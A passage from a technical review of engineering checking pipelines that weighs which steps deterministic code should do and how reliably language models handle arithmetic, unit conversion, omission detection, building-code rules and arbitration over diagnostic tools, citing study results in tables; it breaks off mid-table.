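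An output format does the most damage when it leaves the model no room to reason in writing. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it could write freely, and 10% when it had to put its answer straight into the fields of a function call. The order of the fields could matter for the same reason. The description of LLM-ADAM's judge lists the label first and the rationale later. If a model fills in the fields in that order without reasoning beforehand, it chooses a label before writing any reasons for it.

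Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by splitting the task into two calls. The model first reasons in ordinary text, and a second call puts the result into the required format. Letting the model think before it answered in a single call also recovered most of the loss. An extractor built on a small open model could likewise reason first and format its answer afterwards. Bu and colleagues caution against concluding from their results that messages should be prose where software has to read a list. That caution applies to a pipeline with a calculated comparison.

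### Which side of the comparison to split

The missing information discussed so far was in the case but got lost between steps. Sometimes, though, the defect is something missing from the case itself, such as a guard or an emergency stop. Whether splitting helps find such a defect depends on what the developer splits.

In Zhang's study of single-call judges, breaking an answer into claims often lowered accuracy. The study also tested having the judge break the reference text into claims and check whether the answer covers each one. The clearest results came from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that have several correct answers. For each of 200 questions, the judge saw one complete answer, which it had to label "supported", and one with only the first half of the correct answers, which it had to label "partially supported".

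| What the judge splits | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

The incomplete answers account for most of the differences. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of them when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so a judge that checks them one by one finds support for each and has no list that includes the missing claims. In a smaller test, explicitly asking for completeness didn't close the gap. Splitting both the answer and the reference used more tokens than splitting the reference alone and did worse. Splitting only the reference used 28 to 29% more tokens than splitting neither.

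This advantage depends on defining "complete" strictly. The incomplete ASQA answers lack half of the reference by design, and the winning prompt tells the model to look for gaps. Zhang also labelled 60 examples by hand, more leniently, and counted some correct but incomplete answers as supported. On those labels, splitting the reference came last for every model, though only by a few examples. When other language models wrote the answers, splitting the reference classed most of the nominally complete ones as incomplete.

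*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model judges notice errors in notes of medical consultations. Fox and colleagues either removed a fact from a note or added or altered one, then had a judge score the flawed and intact notes against the transcript. Eight versions of the judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when one had been removed, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt and taking votes didn't produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at.

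What helped was to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The researchers did this in two ways:

| Design | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Same procedure within one call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single call caught more omissions but also raised more false alarms. It cost roughly a tenth as much when each consultation has one note. The improvement therefore comes from listing and checking the facts, which doesn't require separate calls. Both designs still missed most of the omissions. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of notes from three commercial products, concludes that finding such failures is still mainly a job for human reviewers.

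A check of a design against a list of requirements should probably go through the requirements rather than the claims in the design document, though this is an inference that neither study tested. Suppose the requirements for a press include a guard that stops the machine when it opens, an emergency stop within reach and a manual reset after every stop. The design document correctly describes the guard and the emergency stop but doesn't mention the reset. Checking only the document's claims would confirm both and may well lead to the design being accepted. Checking each requirement would reveal that the reset is missing from the document.

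Such a check might work better than the one on medical notes, because engineers have usually written the list already, while the medical pipeline had to extract its list from a conversation. The same idea applies to LLM-ADAM's deviation table, which has a row only where both a value and a range exist. If it had a row for every range in the manual, with "not found in the file" where the value is missing, the table would show the judge which values are missing.

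The check can only be as complete as the list, and language models seem to be poor at finding what a list is missing. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a general-purpose model was highly unreliable at noticing incomplete engineering requirements and almost never noticed incorrect ones. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), an industrial report, says that automated checks against ambiguous or contradictory requirements create false confidence, and recommends recording such requirements separately from those that a program can enforce.

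A check that starts from the requirements can also miss design features that no requirement mentions. For example, the press could satisfy every row of the list and still have a switch that bypasses the guard. Finding the switch takes a second pass that starts from the design and examines what each feature could do. It may be better to run the two passes separately, since judges that split both sides in one call did worse on ASQA than those that split only the reference.

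## Which steps should ordinary code do?

Ordinary code should do the steps that have one right answer and a known way to reach it, such as converting units, looking up a value in a table, subtracting, and checking a range. Deciding whether an out-of-range setting will spoil a part is usually not one of these steps.

Copying values from the input also suits ordinary code. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns operators' shift logs into structured summaries. In the first version, one prompt produced the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. The engineers then checked each field and found that the values for more than half of them already existed in the log, so they had code copy those values and left the sorting and classifying to the model.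 If the model returns its own version of a copied value, such as a severity level, the code keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

On 15 synthetic logs, the share of complete summaries rose from 0% to 47%, and then to 100% after the engineers added entries for sections with nothing to report. The engineers did not make this last change to the single prompt. A summary counted as complete if its sections existed and had content, so the test did not measure whether the model classified the entries correctly.

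### Testing a step before using it

An engineer can test ordinary code in advance because it is deterministic. A check against a range of 190 to 220 °C has only four outcomes: below, within, above and missing. Testing 189.9, 190, 220, 220.1 and an empty field covers all four outcomes and both limits, where programmers most often make mistakes.

With a language model, the developer has to estimate an error rate from a sample. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the developer needs n trials without a single error:

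- n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials. The result holds only for inputs like those in the sample, and the developer has to repeat the trials after changing the model or the prompt.

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a very small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic when given only three cells of the sheet at a time. Only 2,446 such views can occur, and the model handles all of them correctly. Its results are therefore guaranteed to be exact for numbers of any length, as long as the ordinary code that moves the view is correct. Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can give this guarantee if each step can use the earlier steps as input, as in chain-of-thought reasoning.

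### How often do models get numbers wrong?

Older models made the well-known error of claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes this to how models split text into pieces, which can leave them comparing 11 with 9.

Language models compare two numbers less accurately when the numbers are written in different notations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that models always chose the larger number when both were in the same notation. With mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 reached 94.2%. A simple classifier that read the small models' internal states picked the larger number more than 90% of the time, so those states often contained the right answer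 even when the model gave the wrong one.

Mixed units cause similar trouble. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked small open models to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close. The researchers measured closeness as a difference of logarithms:

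- margin = log₁₀(1.10) − log₁₀(1.20) ≈ −0.04

They counted margins between −0.2 and 0.2 as close, which includes quantities that differ by a factor of less than about 1.6. Most engineering range checks have margins this small. For example, a pressure of 1,020 kPa exceeds a limit of 10 bar by a margin of only 0.009. Converting both values to the same unit in code before comparing them removes this difficulty.

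Models can also get the conversion itself wrong. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested five open systems on simple word problems rewritten with exactly equivalent units. Four answered 97.1 to 99.9% correctly, but Mistral Small 4 answered only 69.9% correctly. When asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 cm each, it answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. A format check would accept "3630 meters" because it is a valid number with a valid unit.

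The strongest recent models rarely make mistakes in plain arithmetic. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right, and all of them when the researchers added meaningless filler text. Mohsenvand tested ten language models, without tools, on 220 problems: sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The three strongest models got every product right and failed only on sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits.

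| Task | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Larger of two numbers, mixed notation | Open models, 7–8 billion parameters | 50–70% |
| Larger of two numbers, mixed notation | GPT-4.1 | 94.2% |
| Word problems with converted units | Mistral Small 4 | 69.9% |
| Word problems with converted units | Four other open systems | 97.1–99.9% |
| Four-digit multiplication | GPT-5.5 | 98.5% |
| Long sums and products | Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% |
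| Long sums and products | Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.2% |
| Long sums and products | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.6% |

Checking a nozzle temperature doesn't require a 300-digit sum, and the newest models have closed nearly all of the gap in arithmetic for numbers of ordinary size. However, Mohsenvand's problems didn't include unit conversion. A developer who runs a small open model on site for privacy or to save money still has to expect errors in both arithmetic and unit conversion. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its correct ones, so a user would have had no reason to doubt them.

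### Correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers

Better arithmetic doesn't help if the model starts from invented numbers. *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (2026) lists failures that occurred while developing an assistant that reports on indoor air. In one, the model reported solvent-like vapours at 0.64 parts per million, below a limit of 0.8. The comparison is correct, but the actual reading was 1.25 and the limit was 0.102, so the vapours were at about twelve times the limit. When the developers told the model to cite the source of each limit, it invented another one. It also classified the same reading of 0.08 as too high in one turn and acceptable in the next, because only one of the two searches had found the limit.

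These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such errors occur, but they illustrate why the developers moved the comparison into code. Code that reads the sensor value and the limit from a database can't replace either with a plausible number, and it can report a missing limit.

*EngiBench* (2025), a set of engineering problems, also suggests that calculation is only part of the difficulty. The models tested solved 82.9% of the basic problems on average. Adding the relevant formulas, constants and unit conversions raised this to 85.5%, and rewriting the problems as pure mathematics raised it to 89.4%. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in turning the engineering description into the right calculation, which a calculator can't do.

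If a model extracts the inputs, code can at least check them. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), language models extract the test conditions, which go through several checks before a fixed program uses them. Rules about units and physics catch errors of scale, such as a factor of 1,000. Searching the source document for the model's quotation catches invented values. Neither check finds conditions that the model left out, so a second language model looks for those.

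No single check caught all the errors that the researchers planted. The second model, used as a checker, also needed testing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found most of Qwen-plus's mistakes, but Qwen-plus found none of DeepSeek's and raised many false alarms. The few extraction errors that remained were mostly plausible values, which the program using them can't detect as wrong.

### Writing the whole check in advance

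A developer can use code for more than the arithmetic. In LLM-ADAM, code calculates the deviations, but a language model still chooses each label. In the stronger design, a language model writes a complete checking program once, people test it, and that program then labels every case. The physics rules in the refrigerator study were a program of this kind, but people wrote them.

*ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, applied this design to building rules. Architects in Singapore submit buildings as 3D models, files that list every door, stair and parking bay with its shape and properties. For each of ten requirements, experts supplied a rule interpretation, which sets out the logic in plain language, and a training building in which they had labelled the relevant elements.

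The rule for car parking bays, for example, requires at least 2.4 by 4.8 metres. Its interpretation runs through these checks in order:

1. If the type of the element or the name of the storey is invalid, return "alert", because the building model needs correcting.
2. If the bay is on level 1 or above, return "not applicable".
3. If either side is 10 metres or longer, return "manual check", because the element is probably not a single bay.
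4. Otherwise, return "pass" if the bay is large enough and "fail" if it isn't.

The interpretation doesn't specify how to measure the bay from its 3D shape, so language models have to work that out when they write the Python program. In the full ARCHER system, a planner drafts the approach, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator runs it on the training building and reports what to fix. Code calls the generator and the evaluator in a fixed loop of up to 30 rounds, which stops early if the program matches all the experts' labels.

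The researchers then ran each program on a separate test building. The ten test buildings contain 270 labelled elements in total, with different dimensions and some traps that the training buildings lacked.

### Counting the elements a program misses

A program can fail by giving the wrong label or by overlooking an element altogether. Anand and colleagues therefore use union accuracy:

- union accuracy = elements with the same label from the program and the expert / elements labelled by either

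Suppose an expert passes bays A and B and fails bays C and D. The program gives the same labels for A, B and C but leaves out D because a column in the bay prevents it from measuring. Union accuracy is 3 / 4 = 0.75. If the program also labels a bicycle stand that the rule doesn't cover, the score falls to 3 / 5 = 0.60. Accuracy on only the bays that both labelled would be 100% in either case, which would hide the missed defect in bay D.

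Like ordinary accuracy, the measure gives missed defects and false alarms the same weight.

### What raised the accuracy?

The researchers compared six set-ups on four language models. This table includes the results for DeepSeek-v4-flash, an open model that an organisation can run on its own servers. Its score for set-up 0 is approximate.

| Set-up | Available material | Who writes the program | DeepSeek-v4-flash |
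|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rule interpretation | One agent | 0.50 |
| 1 | Also the training building, without labels | One agent | 0.663 |
| 2 | Also the experts' labels and the resulting scores | One agent | 0.573 |
| 3 | Same as set-up 2 | One agent, told to plan first | 0.649 |
| 4 | Same as set-up 2 | Three agents, called by another language model | 0.946 |
| 5 (ARCHER) | Same as set-up 2 | Three agents, called by code in a fixed loop | 0.954 |

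Averaged over the four models, union accuracy rose from 0.468 in set-up 0 to 0.850 in set-up 5. That comparison overstates the effect of dividing the work, because set-up 0 had neither the training building nor the labels. Set-ups 2 to 5 had the same material, so comparing set-up 2 with set-up 5 comes closer to isolating the split. For three of the models, the total gain separates like this, with the first figure for GPT-5.5 worked out from its reported gains:

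| Model | Set-up 0 | Set-up 2 | Set-up 5 | Gain from the material | Gain from set-up 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 0.74 | 0.947 | 0.976 | 21 points | 3 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | about 0.50 | 0.573 | 0.954 | 7 points | 38 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B (compressed) | 0.215 | 0.172 | 0.556 | −4 points | 38 points |

GPT-5.5 needed the labelled building but could do almost everything else alone. The two open models couldn't make much use of the labels until the researchers divided the work among three agents. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the labels than without any training material.

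For DeepSeek-v4-flash, almost all of that gain came with the move from one agent to three. Using a fixed loop instead of a language model to call the three agents added only 0.008. Across the four models, this change added between 0.008 and 0.245.

The designs also used very different amounts of computation. These are the average costs of writing the program for one requirement, at market prices from July 2026:

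| Model | Set-up 2 | Set-up 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $1.30 | $4.59 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $0.51 | $4.00 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | $0.08 | $1.20 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.004 | $0.56 | about 150 |

A fairer test would give the single agent the same budget. DeepSeek-v4-flash could write about 15 programs independently and keep the one that does best on the training building. Without that test, we can't rule out that some of the 38 points come from extra attempts rather than from dividing the work.

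Difficulty also affects the cost. With GPT-5.5, the program for motorcycle bays cost $0.57, and the one for the clear width of staircases cost $24.35. These figures exclude the experts' time for writing the interpretations and labelling the buildings. But the costs are one-off, because the finished program checks later buildings without calling a language model.

All six set-ups in ARCHER write a program, and none uses a language model to label the elements directly. ARCHER can therefore show which way of writing programs works best, but not whether a program is more accurate than a single-prompt classifier.

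### Did the researchers choose the best version on the test data?

The ARCHER paper gives conflicting accounts of which version of each program it scored. The results section refers to the "best-scoring checkpoint" (saved version), and a formula defines the chosen program as the one with the highest score on the test building. But in the step-by-step description of the algorithm, the system returns the last version and the agents never have access to the test building. The software did score every version on the test building in the background, so choosing by test score was possible.

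Choosing that way would inflate the results, especially for set-ups that produce many versions. If the versions were all equally good and their scores scattered around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of three independent versions would score about 0.93 on average, and the best of 30 about 0.96. Successive versions of one program resemble each other, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

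An effect of this size could explain GPT-5.5's gain of 3 points but probably not the gains of 38 points. The smallest differences are also unreliable. The door-height requirement has only seven test elements, so one more correct door would raise a model's overall average by 1 / 7 / 10 = 0.014, which is more than the fixed loop added for DeepSeek-v4-flash. The researchers also report only one run of each combination.

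Some failures were almost complete, which the averages don't show. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.963 on car parking bays but 0.042 on sewer lines, where the program has to work out from the shapes alone which pipes connect which manholes. Averaged over all the models and set-ups, scores were much lower on sewer lines (0.49) and fire-escape routes (0.60) than on car parking bays (0.80). But in the full ARCHER system, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-flash both scored 1.000 on fire-escape routes, higher than they scored on car parking bays.

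### Other building-code checkers

*Automatic Building Code Review* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' direct answers with results calculated by code. The test question was how much lighting power ASHRAE 90.1, an American energy standard, allows in a bank of 500 square metres. Models that answered directly or from retrieved passages of the standard gave figures including 5,500, 7,585, 5,400 and 3,019 watts. When the model instead passed the building type and area to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's checking software, it got the correct 3,019 watts every time.

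The wrong answers came mainly from using the wrong table. Larger models often took values from an appendix that serves a different purpose, possibly because those values are more common online. Better arithmetic wouldn't have fixed these errors, which COMcheck avoided by choosing the right entry. However, the comparison covers only one question, and COMcheck can check only the rules its developers have encoded.

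In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared models at an earlier stage, where the model turns Singapore's building rules into program outlines, which list the functions a checking program needs without their contents. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 664 examples. On 68 others, its outlines matched the reference programs more closely than did the outlines from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, whose prompts included one or two similar examples.

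The match depends heavily on names, so a model can lose points for a sensible function with an unexpected name. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), the trained model scored 0.71 and the general models 0.87 to 0.96, but human experts doing a related task differ from each other by about 0.63. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether finished programs would give the right verdicts, as ARCHER's tests do.

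### What happens when the conditions change?

Large buildings already monitor their equipment with coded rules. An engineer writes a condition such as "temperature above 80 °F", perhaps with a minimum duration. Software checks it against sensor readings, and a technician who gets the alert decides what to inspect. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, tested whether language models could help with the technician's decision. They generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 engineer-written rules for 16 types of equipment. Each question gives the conditions that triggered a rule and asks which maintenance action is appropriate, or which one doesn't fit.

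The best of 29 models scored 73.6%, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0%. The researchers then changed the questions:

- With ten answer options, the best model lost 13.8 points, and smaller models lost more than 60% of their accuracy.
- With the rules rewritten as prose, models lost 4.2 points on average.
- With the conditions inverted, the best model still chose the original answer 63% of the time, although it was now wrong.

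Inverting a condition is the most worrying change for a safety check. Suppose a high room temperature points to a closed cooling valve. If the question instead describes a room that isn't too warm, the valve is no longer the right answer. A model that still chooses it has probably recognised a familiar rule without evaluating the condition. Code that evaluates "temperature > 80" returns false when the temperature is 80 or below.

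DiagnosticIQ doesn't measure how well models evaluate conditions on raw readings. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) found that all the models it tested reliably compared single readings with limits. Together, the two results support having code evaluate the conditions, even where the model can make the comparisons, and asking the model only what to do next.

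### What code can't settle

A program that contains a mistake will repeat it in every similar case. One of ARCHER's test cases is a car bay 5.05 metres long that runs up a 25° slope. Seen from above, it measures 5.05 × cos 25° = 4.58 metres. A program that measures the plan view will fail this bay, although its length along the slope exceeds the required 4.8 metres.

ARCHER's published program for motorcycle bays measures them in plan view, so a bay 2.6 metres long on the same slope would measure 2.36 metres and fail for being shorter than 2.5. The unusual cases in the motorcycle test concern the space around the bay, so a high score on that test wouldn't rule out this fault. The program would make no such errors in a flat car park, but on a ramp it could reject every bay of that length. Once someone notices the errors, one correction to the program fixes them all, which isn't possible with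 a model's scattered errors.

The interpretation that people supply can also be wrong. If an expert writes that the rule exempts level 1 when it doesn't, the labels in the training building will probably contain the same mistake. The program can then match every label and still skip every bay on level 1. Anand and colleagues assume that the interpretations and labels are faithful to the regulations and leave open how reliably experts write and check them.

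A program can convert units exactly and still apply the wrong limit. Wan and colleagues point out that the American and metric editions of ASHRAE 90.1 don't always match. One threshold is 25,000 square feet in the American edition, which equals 2,323 square metres, but 2,300 square metres in the metric edition. A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore above the metric threshold and below the American one. The program needs the applicable edition as an input, in addition to the correct conversion factor.

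Other conditions have no complete definition to encode. A person can see whether a parking bay is usable, but Anand and colleagues list four reasonable ways to measure a bay, and none gives the right clear width when a column stands in it. Designers can also draw the same layout in unlimited ways, so a rule for one leaves others uncovered. This is why the program can return "manual check".

In the multi-sensor test, the models gave no precautionary warning when several readings were elevated at once, and a program with one limit per sensor wouldn't give one either. Engineers could add a rule that triggers when, say, three readings exceed 80% of their limits, but they would have to anticipate the danger and justify the 80% threshold. Similarly, ARCHER checks each regulatory rule separately, so it can't detect when two of them conflict.

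## How reliable is the language model at the steps that need judgement?

Code can calculate that a value is out of range, but a person or a model still has to decide what that means. In some pipelines the language model makes this decision last, after a tool has supplied a diagnosis, while in others its judgements come first and serve as inputs to a fixed table. Models made many mistakes in tests of both arrangements, and instructing them to weigh the evidence or reason in writing did not reliably help.

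### A language model above a diagnostic tool

If a plant already has a trained classifier that names faults from sensor readings, a developer could add a language model that reads the sensor evidence and the classifier's diagnosis, then gives the final label. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested whether this works better than the classifier alone.

The main test used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant. The plant operated normally in 25 runs, and each of five faults, such as a lost feed or a sticking cooling valve, was present in another 25. Code summarised how far each of 52 process variables had moved from its normal value. The diagnostic tool was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained on 300 other runs.

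Seven language models labelled every run three times. The first prompt contained only the summary. The second was identical, which showed how often the models' answers changed by chance. The third added one sentence giving the tool's diagnosis.

| Source of the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone (average of seven) | 64.67% |
| Language model with the tool's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Tool alone | 83.33% |
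| Perfect selector | 92.76% |

The perfect selector is right whenever the model alone or the tool alone was right. Nobody could build it, because it would need the correct answer to choose between them, but it shows how much combining the two could improve accuracy.

The tool's diagnosis raised the models' accuracy by 12.8 points, but the combination was still 5.9 points less accurate than the tool alone (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0). A study that compared only the first two rows would have missed this shortfall and reported a success.

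### Missed corrections and harmful acceptances

Seven models and 150 runs give 1,050 labels. Kim's counts show where the combination went wrong:

| Who was right before the combination | Labels | Combination right | Combination wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Only the tool | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Only the model | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |

In the 140 errors in the second row, the tool had the right answer, but the model had started with a wrong one and the final label was still wrong. Kim calls these missed corrections. The 15 errors in the third row are harmful acceptances, in which the model gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong diagnosis. The models missed 47.5% of the possible corrections and gave up 15.2% of their own right answers.

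Compared with the tool alone, the combination fixed 87 errors (84 + 3) and made 149 new ones (140 + 9). The net loss of 62 correct labels accounts for the 5.9-point drop.

The averages hide very different behaviour:

| Model | Right alone | Right with the tool | Corrections used | Own right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
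| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and the tool each labelled 125 runs correctly, but the two sets of runs differed. Picking the correct label whenever either one had it would have given 140. Opus used none of the tool's corrections, so adding the tool did not improve its score. Claude Sonnet 5 copied the tool almost every time and labelled one more run correctly than the tool did. No model was good at both using correct diagnoses and rejecting wrong ones.

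### Why telling the model to arbitrate did not help

Kim then told the models that both sources could be wrong and that they should choose the diagnosis the evidence supported better, without automatically deferring to either source. Another version also reminded each model of the answer it had given alone.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Missed corrections (of 295) | Harmful acceptances (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
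| Tool's diagnosis only | 77.4% | 140 | 15 |
| With the instruction to arbitrate | 76.1% | 161 | 6 |
| With the instruction and the model's earlier answer | 72.2% | 215 | 0 |

The instruction made the models more sceptical of the tool in general, but no better at recognising when it was wrong. It prevented 9 harmful acceptances but caused 21 more missed corrections. The tool was right in about three-quarters of the cases where only one source was right, so general scepticism was bound to cause more errors than it prevented.

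The models also had little basis for deciding whether to trust the tool's diagnosis. The prompt didn't give the tool's accuracy or its typical mistakes, and it introduced the diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence". Kim acknowledges that this wording may have encouraged the models to discount the diagnosis. Extra reasoning before the answer didn't clearly improve accuracy with the tool. For four of the models, a higher reasoning setting raised accuracy by 5.2 points without the tool but by only 2.2 points with it, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

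In other studies, models had the opposite problem and relied too much on their tools. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, had small Qwen2.5 models sort research papers by subject with help from a trained classifier. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, gave the classifier's label about 98% of the time. It could also request a score that flags likely errors, but in 83% of cases it made only one request, for the label. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted the results of three kinds of tool and tested 14 models. They adopted the corrupted results more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. Prompting the models to verify results reduced this, with little loss when the results were correct. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that a model can do worse with persistently misleading results than with none.

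A developer therefore can't assume that a model will trust a tool too much or too little. A test has to count both kinds of error and include the tool alone for comparison.

### Normal runs change the ranking

The tool's lead over the combination depends on the mix of runs. Kim's counts for normal runs make it possible to separate them from the faulty ones:

| Source of the label | Right on normal runs | Right on faulty runs |
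|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 95% | 59% |
| Language model with the tool's diagnosis | 90% | 75% |
| Tool alone | 44% | 91% |

The tool raised a false alarm in 14 of the 25 normal runs. The models' tendency to reject alarms was useful here, because they rejected most of the false ones.

In the test, only one run in six was normal. If nine in ten were normal, the tool alone would be right 49% of the time, the combination 89% and the model alone 92%. The combination is right more often than the tool once about a quarter of the runs are normal. These figures are based on only 25 normal runs. The model alone names the right fault in only 59% of faulty runs, so its higher overall accuracy doesn't make it the safest choice.

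Code might use this pattern better than a prompt could. Every false alarm that the models accepted from the tool was for the same fault, the sticking condenser valve. A rule could accept the tool's other diagnoses and send only that one for a second check. Kim didn't test rules or trained methods for combining the two sources. The gap to the perfect selector may also be unusually large here, because Kim chose a tool that disagreed with the models often enough to make the test informative.

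### What the bearing tests add

Kim ran similar comparisons on three sets of vibration recordings from ball bearings. On two of them, 22 comparisons had enough data to interpret. The combination was clearly better than the stronger of its two sources in one, clearly worse in three, and not distinguishable in the other 18. On the third set, from Case Western Reserve University, the tools were right 92% and 96% of the time, and all 28 combinations scored below them. The tools made only three to six errors on this set, so the language model had few mistakes to correct and many right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

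The Case Western recordings were more useful for testing what makes a model keep a correct answer. Kim gave the models deliberately wrong diagnoses, attributed to an engineer, and varied the description of the vibration. One version gave general statistics, such as the share of energy in each frequency band. The other also gave the frequencies at which each kind of damage should appear. For example, a crack in a bearing's outer ring causes a knock whenever a ball rolls over it. In one recording, the predicted rate was 107.3 knocks per second, and the signal had a peak at 108.4, more than 23 times as strong as its surroundings.

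Kim looked only at cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from both versions. Wrong advice overturned 34% of these answers on average with the general statistics, after subtracting changes that also occurred without advice, but under 10% with the expected frequencies. This supports doing reference grounding and comparison before the judgement, because a model is harder to mislead when it has the expected value beside the measured one.

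The benefit isn't general, however. Grouping the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem, without adding anything new, didn't make the models more resistant. More specific evidence can also shift errors from one kind to another. On the XJTU-SY bearings, it had these effects on the models' answers without advice:

| Measure | General statistics | With fault-specific evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy bearings labelled faulty | 26.1% | 87.5% |
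| Faulty bearings labelled healthy | 48.3% | 0.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 50.0% | 51.4% |

Accuracy barely changed, but missed defects almost disappeared and false alarms more than tripled. Similarly, the best LLM-ADAM pipeline caught nearly every defective print file but rejected many good ones.

### Letting code decide which evidence counts

Instructing a language model to weigh its sources doesn't guarantee that it will. *Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) moves part of that weighing into code. Its system diagnoses bearings and motors from vibration and other sensor signals. A deterministic program, the host, controls which measurements the model may request and marks how far the model should rely on each result.

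The host first finds the most similar labelled recording for each possible class. Language-model roles compare the new signal with these references and list plausible classes. The final role, the Judge, then investigates:

1. The Judge names the signal properties that are still unclear, such as how often a pattern repeats.
2. The host offers the tools that measure those properties.
3. The Judge commits to a set of tools before seeing any results, and can't measure the same property again later. This prevents it from repeating a measurement until the result suits its theory.
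4. The host runs each tool on the new signal and also on one reference recording per class, whose labels it knows. If the tool names every reference correctly, its result counts as "corroborative". Otherwise it is only "advisory" and shouldn't overturn other evidence by itself.
5. The Judge proposes a class. The host admits it if the class was already a candidate before the measurements and at least one round of measurement took place.

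The check in step 4 uses a small test of the tool on the case at hand instead of relying on the model's confidence, but the test is coarse. With three classes, a tool that is right 80% of the time passes about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and one that guesses at random has a 1 in 27 chance of passing. The host also doesn't require the final class to agree with the corroborative results, so the Judge can follow the procedure and still draw the wrong conclusion.

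On 330 recordings from a customer's production line, the system reached an accuracy of 74.6% and a macro-F1 of 0.740, more than 12 points above the strongest alternative. On representative samples from three public datasets, its average macro-F1 was 0.592, 7.5 points above the strongest alternative. Nguyen and colleagues also report a large lead on a set of hard cases, but they chose those cases because many of the conventional models had got them wrong, which partly explains those models' low scores on them.

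Unlike Kim's combinations, Agentic4PDM improved on the trained classifiers whose predictions it received. On two of the public datasets, it fixed one classifier's errors in 19.9% of cases and made new errors in 10.2%. Kim's combination fixed the chemical-plant tool's errors in 8.3% of cases and made new ones in 14.2%. However, Agentic4PDM's classifiers were right only about 40% of the time, so they left far more errors to fix than the chemical-plant tool, which was 83% accurate. Removing the classifiers' predictions lowered Agentic4PDM's accuracy by only about two points on the representative samples, so most of its performance came from the references and measurements.

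Nguyen and colleagues also removed the controls while keeping the model, Qwen3.6-27B, and the tools the same. They did this on 906 recordings of bearings from Paderborn University:

| Version | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
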